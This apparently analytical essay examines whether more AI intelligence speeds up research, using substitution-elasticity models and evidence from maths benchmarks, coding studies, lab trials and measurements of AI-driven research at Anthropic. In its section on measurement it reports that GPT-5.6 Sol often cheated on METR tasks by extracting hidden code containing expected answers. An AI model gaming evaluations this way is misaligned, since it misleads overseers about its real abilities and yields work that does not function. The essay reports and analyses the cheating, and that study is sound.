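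Forecasters can also adopt a reading of history without meaning to. Bostrom rejected arguments like Kurzweil's and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini reply that many of these experts may have held their views because of such arguments. In the survey they criticise, only 31% of those invited responded, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences its authors had organised.

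Fisher and Severini list three questions that every forecast must answer: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. They think scientific proof can't settle any of them. That seems too pessimistic about the growth of innovation, since researchers can measure from year to year whether it is speeding up, even if they can't prove that a trend will continue.

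The dispute between the cognitive-niche and cultural-niche accounts bears on that question too. If invention has usually been limited by a shortage of reasoning, adding a lot of reasoning should speed it up. If progress has depended more on the number of trials and on how well people pass on the results, extra reasoning will help only as far as it improves those. There are historical cases like Franklin's, in which intelligent people lacked the local culture, but none in which intelligence suddenly rose while culture stayed the same.

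## What extra intelligence adds when other inputs stay fixed

No one has seen intelligence rise sharply while everything else stayed the same, so economists study the question with models. They treat research as the product of several inputs, including thinking and experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking can easily replace experiments, greater intelligence alone could speed up invention a great deal, but if it can't, a shortage of experiments will soon hold invention back.

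### A thousand times more thinking

Let C be cognitive work, such as having ideas and designing experiments, and let P be the physical inputs, such as experiments, equipment and computing power. Together they produce a research output, R. A common formula keeps the elasticity, σ (sigma), the same however much of each input there is:

R = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The two ½s in the formula give the inputs equal weight. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs are like drivers and lorries, and ten more drivers deliver nothing extra without more lorries. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes R = C^½ × P^½.

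If C and P both start at 1, R is also 1. Now raise C to 1,000 and leave P alone.

- At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so R = 1 ÷ (½ × 0.001 + ½ × 1) = 1 ÷ 0.5005 ≈ 2.
- At an elasticity of 1, R = 1,000^½ × 1^½ ≈ 32.
- At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½, so R = (½ × 31.62 + ½ × 1)² = 16.31² ≈ 266.

The table adds two elasticities between 0.5 and 1, as well as a smaller and an unlimited increase in thinking.

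| Elasticity | Output if C rises 10-fold | Output if C rises 1,000-fold | Output if C rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), however much thinking is added. The alloy laboratory that had to run ten trials per alloy had a ceiling for a similar reason. Such a ceiling violates the "no early cap" condition for an independent driver only if it is low. A ceiling of 2 would stop the gains almost at once, while a ceiling of 32 would still leave room to transform research.

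The rows also differ much less after a 10-fold increase than after a 1,000-fold one, so experience with moderately better thinking is a poor guide to the effects of vastly better thinking.

The result also depends on the weight given to cognitive work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of 1 but sets this weight at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. With that weight, the 1,000-fold increase raises output 126-fold (1,000^0.7) instead of 32-fold. The 0.7 could be too high, because some of that labour is physical, such as mixing chemicals and repairing machines. But the paper argues that AI might also do work that currently counts as a non-labour expense.

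### From research to technological change

More research output doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress if discoveries keep getting harder. Economists express this with an idea-production equation:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

Here A is the level of technology and δ (delta) is a constant. As in the growth equation for self-improving systems, λ measures how much additional research contributes, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

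*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. It describes growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds across many industries, products and firms that the number of researchers is rising while their productivity falls sharply. One of its examples is chip research, which Thorstad also cites.

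Suppose λ and β are both 1, and cognitive work rises 1,000-fold once and then stays there. At an elasticity of 1, research output and the growth rate both rise 32-fold. But each doubling of technology halves the growth rate, so it returns to its original level after five doublings. This takes only one doubling at an elasticity of 0.5, and about eight at an elasticity of 2. So even a very large increase in cognitive work speeds up growth only temporarily, unless cognitive work keeps increasing.

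AI might provide that continuing increase, because better algorithms allow the same chips to run more artificial researchers, who could then improve the algorithms further. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when this feedback would cause explosive growth with a fixed amount of computing power.

- If the elasticity is above 1, λ must be greater than β.
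- If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of cognitive work must be greater than β. With equal weights, λ must therefore be more than twice β.
- If it is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. An elasticity of 0.95 is therefore very different from one of 1.05 if the process continues indefinitely, but over a few years the difference could be too small to notice.

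### Estimates for AI research

Before anyone had estimated the elasticity for AI research, critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis used figures from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which with equal weights gives a ceiling of about 5. But factories differ from AI companies in many ways, and economists usually observe only small changes in the ratio of labour to equipment.

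Whitfill and Wu instead studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If computing power can easily replace staff, companies should have used much more of it per employee, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of computing raises computing per employee about sixfold.

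They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, not just computing power. The biggest models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same 27 observations therefore suggest that staff and computing replace each other easily or hardly at all, depending on the assumption.

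The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing used for training. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it holds the number of large experiments constant. The one-third figure is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

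The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, though its margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow output to rise almost 300-fold, so computing might not limit progress for some time.

Even with an elasticity of exactly 1, software progress might not accelerate without more computing. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies, leaving cognitive work a weight of about one third. A 1,000-fold increase in cognitive work would then raise output only 10-fold. They also estimate the "returns" to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when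 research input doubles once. Returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more computing. Their central estimate for language models was about 1.9, but the low weight of cognitive work cuts this to about 0.6. They stress that the underlying data are poor. For example, they used the number of published papers as one measure of research input.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, to describe how easily one research task can replace another. This number comes from an existing model of AI automation, not from measurements in AI companies. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for experiments slows research.

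A paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues calls the pair's own elasticity findings "inconclusive". It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much improvements in AI raise research productivity. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. An increase of about 1% in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, and recent returns to research are about 1. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point now raises it by 9%, and that this effect is growing.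 But a shortage of computing could reduce this effect again, so extending the recent trend would assume that the elasticity is high enough.

### Is thinking what research lacks?

Other writers dispute the importance of intelligence without using a formula. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that physicists could be 1,000 times smarter and still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Similarly, researchers who study ageing have to wait for cells to age.

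Extra thinking can produce better hypotheses before the equipment arrives, but choosing between them may still require the equipment. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, without the collider that found it in 2012. Kelly's claim about the physicists implies an elasticity of 0 in their field, which is too strong because they made the prediction before they could test it.

In his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that a person's circumstances put a hard limit on what their intelligence can achieve. As evidence, he said that people with an IQ of 170 were no more likely than those with an IQ of 130 to have a great impact on their field. This is weak evidence about machines, because very few people have such high scores, and IQ ranks people without measuring how much more cognitive work one person can do than another.

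Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the explosion hypothesis, replied that year by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species began in similar surroundings, but only humans reached the Moon. The comparison shows that surroundings are not a fixed limit, because intelligent beings can change them. However, this took humans hundreds of thousands of years and relied on cumulative culture. The comparison therefore suggests that intelligence can largely replace other inputs in the long run, but we can infer little from it about what intelligence could do in five years.

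In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He adapted the term from economics to mean how much a little more intelligence adds to a particular task when other factors also limit it. He listed five such factors.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and machines move only so fast.
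- Some fields lack data, and more thinking cannot make up for it.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well.
- Laws, habits and the need for consent slow people down.
- Physical laws make some things impossible.

Amodei nevertheless expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is about a tenfold acceleration, which matches the figure in the table for a 1,000-fold increase in thinking at an elasticity of 0.83. Amodei and Kelly name many of the same obstacles, so they disagree mainly about how much acceleration those obstacles allow.

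The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is the right thing to focus on, rather than intelligence. Like Jebari and Lundborg, they point out that people gained power through better tools and knowledge, not better brains. A more intelligent AI system would therefore not automatically be more powerful, and people could limit its power by controlling its access to resources.

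The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but the two can still be closely connected. A system that designs profitable products could earn its owners the money for more equipment, and so gain power through its intelligence. How quickly this happens depends on how easily money can be turned into working equipment, which can't be inferred from the distinction alone.

### Finding ways round a bottleneck

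People who expect rapid progress object that holding the other inputs fixed assumes the point in dispute, because a more intelligent researcher would design better experiments, replace some with simulations and invent cheaper equipment. Amodei similarly expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but less so as it is used to get round them.

Making experiments more efficient has the same effect in the formula as running more of them. If more capable researchers learn as much from one experiment as others do from ten, P effectively rises to 10, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 2 to 20. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that experiments in AI research would become more efficient almost automatically. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run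 twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips.

Extra intelligence helps less if researchers need experiments close to the size of the biggest models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. This is good evidence that the experiments aren't strictly necessary, but weaker evidence that thinking replaced them, since total computing power was also growing rapidly.

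Some evidence also suggests that small experiments miss the most valuable improvements. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic changes that help large models most also need the most computing power to find and test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that work better at larger scales. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would find many improvements, but most would be minor.

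Simulation works well in fields where the details it leaves out make little difference. Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out, and that everything real makes some difference. But almost nothing astronomers leave out makes a noticeable difference to the date of an eclipse, so they can calculate it centuries ahead in a fraction of a second. When a metal cracks in an unknown way, nobody can tell in advance what is safe to leave out.

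In AI research, experiments are computations, so simulating one may not save any computing. Davidson mentions the extreme case of unlimited AI researchers who do all of an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, which shows that thinking could in principle completely replace running the experiment. In practice, the researchers would need chips to run on, probably far more than the experiment would, as Davidson recognises when he calls the idea unfeasible.

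The most important part of the reply starts from the finding that estimates of the elasticity between labour and equipment tend to be higher over longer periods. To explain this, Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that a factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years its managers find methods that suit a larger workforce. Long-run growth fits an elasticity of about 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks instead of decades, so the higher elasticity would apply almost immediately. He thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case computing would limit progress only in the later stages of an explosion.

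The argument therefore assumes that the elasticity rises over time, and that thinking determines how fast it rises. With equal weights, a 1,000-fold increase in thinking would only double research output at an elasticity of 0.5, but would raise it 32-fold at an elasticity of 1. But factories took so long to change because they had to build new machines, train people and discover which methods failed, as well as find a new method. If reorganising research also requires new equipment, the long-run elasticity does not apply while equipment stays fixed. The assumption is more plausible for AI software, which a company can change without building anything, than for chemistry or metallurgy.

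A bottleneck can also become less important without any change in the elasticity. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over an increasing share of research tasks, starting with those that take people the least time. Each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people, so only about 1% of that work remains after five doublings. This is why an explosion is possible in the model even though the elasticity is below 1. However, the scarce input that AI replaces in the model is human work, so the model doesn't show that AI could replace experiments in the same way.

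Removing one bottleneck can also expose another. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI systems than others, which could cause growth to spurt and then stall. If two steps each use half of the computing and AI eliminates nearly all the computing needed for one of them, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling until someone improves the other step.

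Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could make training at least 100,000 times as efficient within a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden consider a smaller acceleration more likely. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These forecasts depend heavily on judgment, and they concern AI software, not technology in general.

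The alloy laboratory shows how the reply might work outside computing. Its staff could design a rig that tests ten samples at once, which would raise the ceiling from ten alloys a year to 100, but they would first have to build it. They might also invent a one-week corrosion test to replace the year-long one, but to trust it, they would have to compare its results with what happens to real samples over a year. If the quick test proved reliable, later alloys of the same family could reach customers much sooner. For an unfamiliar family of metals, the staff might have to wait another year.

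## What each view predicts about acceleration, and the record so far

We need observations to know how quickly research speeds up, because a formula can only show what follows from a given elasticity. One way to test a view of intelligence is to work out where progress should accelerate first if the view is right, and then check where it has. AI systems improved enormously between the middle of 2025 and the end of 2026, while laboratories and their staff changed much less. This period comes closer to a clean experiment than anything in the earlier history of invention, although spending on chips rose at the same time.

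### Deriving the predictions

On the capacity view, more intelligent AI systems should speed up any work that a shortage of thinking holds back, whether in algebra or metallurgy. The speedup may vary by field, because thinking is scarcer in some than in others. But work that consists almost entirely of thinking should speed up a great deal, and if one field of this kind speeds up, the others should soon follow.

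The moderate form of the embodied view is that a system needs contact with whatever it is learning about. Progress should then be fast in digital fields, where a computer can run the trials itself, and slow where someone has to handle materials, build equipment or wait for cells to grow. The strong form is that a system without a body never acquires general ability. Such a system might do well at particular tasks but would fail at unfamiliar ones, even in digital fields.

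The attribution view implies no particular rate of progress. If "intelligence" is an observer's description, reasonable measures of it may show the same systems progressing at quite different rates. Technological change should depend on what the systems can do and are allowed to do, however observers describe them.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Progress speeds up wherever work is cognitive | Little gain in cognitive work where nothing physical is scarce |
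| Embodied, moderate | Progress is fast in digital fields and slow where bodies and experiments are needed | Physical fields speeding up as much as digital ones without more experiments |
| Embodied, strong | Disembodied systems reach no general ability | A disembodied system that copes with unfamiliar problems in many fields |
| Attribution | No rate by itself, but results vary with the measure, and change follows what systems are able and allowed to do | All reasonable measures giving about the same rate |

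Rapid progress in a digital field fits both the capacity view and the moderate embodied view. Telling them apart requires evidence from physical fields and from digital work that has not sped up much. But digital fields are also often the ones in which a computer can check the results, as in AlphaZero's self-play, so a gap between digital and physical progress that seems to come from the need for a body may instead come from how easily results can be checked.

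### Mathematics

The most dramatic progress on digital tasks has been on FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all levels of FrontierMath, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Errors in the answer key can make a system look weaker than it is, but they explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a system that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved only about 9% of the remaining problems.

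This result favours the capacity view and the moderate embodied view equally. It also counts somewhat against the strong embodied view, since GPT-6 Astra has no body and the problems were new. A defender of the strong view could reply that a problem with a checkable answer belongs to what Jaeger calls a small world, in which someone has already defined everything. That is a fair reply, but much of engineers' work belongs to a small world too.

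### From code to finished software

Writing software is digital too, yet much of the gain from AI disappears between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to records of their use of AI tools. They counted commits, the individual changes that developers save. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work interactively with the developer, and 180% with agents that work autonomously.

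MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases than developers without AI. More new apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With equal weights in the substitution formula, this would limit the gain in output to 26%, however much work the AI did. That is close to the observed 30%, but the agreement is not independent evidence because both figures come from the same developers.

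The finding counts against the idea that work speeds up simply because it is digital. The limit here was human effort, not contact with the physical world. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same limit at an AI company, where human review became the constraint as its model, Claude, wrote more of the code.

Defenders of the capacity view can answer that reviewing code and deciding what to build are also cognitive work, which AI had not yet taken over. If they are right, the gap between commits and releases should close as AI gets better at those steps, but the gap between releases and downloads may remain because people have limited time to use apps.

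### Laboratories and robots

The most careful evidence on physical work is a randomised trial, which comes close to changing one factor while holding the rest fixed. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that included measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The people who judged success did not know who had used AI.

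The main test was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the trial could not rule out AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

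The small overall benefit is what the moderate embodied view predicts, but the details fit it less well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which requires careful handling. In that task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The group with AI did slightly worse at the final step of assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and it isn't obvious that a body would have prevented these mistakes.

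Two other findings support opposing views. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video of someone's hands shows things that written instructions leave out. But participants without AI were more likely to grow cells successfully if they had scored well on a nonverbal reasoning test. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if general ability helps with physical work.

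The trial also cannot show that laboratory work lags behind mathematics. That summer, the best AI system solved only about 5% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, so the models that gave novices so little help were not yet good at research mathematics either. To compare the two rates of progress, researchers would have to repeat the trial with later models.

Other projects have connected AI to machines that run experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and that Ginkgo's robots had tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, making the protein cost about 40% less than the previous best. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

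A model without a body therefore did useful physical research once it had robots, which supports Chalmers's reply that AI can build in embodiment. But the research relied on tens of thousands of physical trials, which fits the moderate embodied view equally well. No team of human biochemists had the same robots for the same number of rounds, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices and how much from testing so many mixtures.

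An older project shows that identifying samples, as well as making them, can be slow. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and several colleagues then argued that the laboratory's software had analysed many of the measurements incorrectly and that none of the materials was new. An alloy laboratory with such a system might produce samples faster than its staff could identify them.

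Humanoid robots have quickly become faster runners. The winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, the winning robot took about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. This counts against the prediction that progress will be slow on all physical tasks. However, running repeats much the same movement thousands of times, so engineers can train robots to do it in simulation. A robot laboratory technician would have to handle many different objects, so race results are a poor guide to how soon robots could do that job.

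### AI research at Anthropic

An intelligence explosion would have to begin in AI research, which is digital but needs experiments on scarce chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's own research is done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the second-highest level, AI "leads" a task, meaning it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

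Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from July's work records and internal messages. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude, the system under study, investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind of task was.

Even if the ratings are right, they do not show how much faster the research went. Suppose the tasks that Claude led used to take 26% of researchers' time, and Claude cut that to zero while everything else took as long as before. Research would then go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also collaborated on most of the other tasks, so the real effect could be larger.

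In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was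 confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The estimate of 1.9 is still below two, and METR's data included internal models that finished training after Anthropic published its August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the earlier models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

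If AI caused more than half of the extra 0.9, it had raised the rate of progress by a factor of at least about 1.45. This is the strongest evidence yet that more capable AI speeds up the development of AI, and so meets the effect condition in this field. But nobody raised the ability of AI while holding the rest of the company fixed, and outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster too.

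Staff reported gains much larger than this estimate. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. They may have overestimated, or the model may have been too new to affect the scores of finished models. Inputs other than cognitive work may also have held research back. In the substitution formula with equal weights, a 12-fold increase in cognitive work raises output only 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. METR reported no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

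A twofold acceleration also does not show that AI meets the own-growth condition. METR ruled out a speed-up in the growth of training compute, but that does not show that progress would have continued if compute had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. By their rough calculation, the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to produce such acceleration. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

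Cunningham and colleagues also explain how AI research could accelerate without much effect on other technology. The feedback loop needs only "narrow" capabilities, those that help improve algorithms. "Broad" capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy, could lag if they depend on data that is hard to get. They think a narrow acceleration might extend to mathematics and programming, because results in these fields are easy to verify. This resembles the prediction of the moderate embodied view, but here the dividing line is how easily someone can verify the work, whether or not verifying it requires a body.

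METR's evidence does not rule out such a narrow acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up might apply only to "well-specified" tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to "messy" ones that are harder to define.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested messy tasks directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments on rented chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

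The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help beyond some logistical fixes. They did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had expected, since nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not resolve. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

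The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own and abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents then added caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

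This result counts against a simple version of the capacity view. The work was cognitive, and the agents left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent, so that budget did not limit them. They were also much better at engineering than at judging when a question was worth pursuing, which is surprising if both depend on one general ability. A defender of the view can reply that the agents did not yet have enough of that ability.

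The moderate embodied view does not explain the failure either, because the research was entirely digital. Jaeger's version explains it better, because he argues that algorithms cannot deal with a large world in which the problem itself is unclear. But two failed papers are not enough to establish a permanent limit, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued publicly against treating intelligence as the main source of power. Kirgis and colleagues add that they do not know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving scores on a fixed measure, progress could accelerate for a long time before this weakness mattered.

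### How the answer depends on the measure

The attribution view predicts that measurements of the same system will differ according to choices that observers make. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear example. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate of its time horizon depends on how evaluators count these attempts.

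| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate lies far outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates for the same model is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal a year and a half of progress. METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

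The measure matters here because observers disagree about the goal. Cheating counts as success if the goal is a high score, but as failure if the goal is to solve the problem as intended. The figures therefore vary with the frame, as Abel and colleagues would expect, but a forecaster who cares about invention has good reason to prefer the second reading, since code that fools a test does not help anyone who needs the program to work. Part of the uncertainty also comes from the tests themselves, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks.

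The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration similarly depends on which models are counted. Adding the latest internal models raises it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An observer who counts only released models can argue that there was one jump in 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but thezvi points out that this argument fails once internal models are included.

These problems may get worse as AI improves. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that AI systems reach top scores within months on tests that the designers had expected to stay difficult for years. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. But people who disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon can still agree on which programs it wrote and whether they run.

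Acceleration also depends on what AI systems are allowed to do. Anthropic said it would expect its figures to shift if companies coordinated the pace of AI development. Its restrictions on individual actions had little effect on the amount of work done. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company's monitors blocked only about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August. An agreement to slow down could reduce the pace of research much more without making any existing model less capable, so a forecaster who tracked only the models' intelligence would miss its effect.
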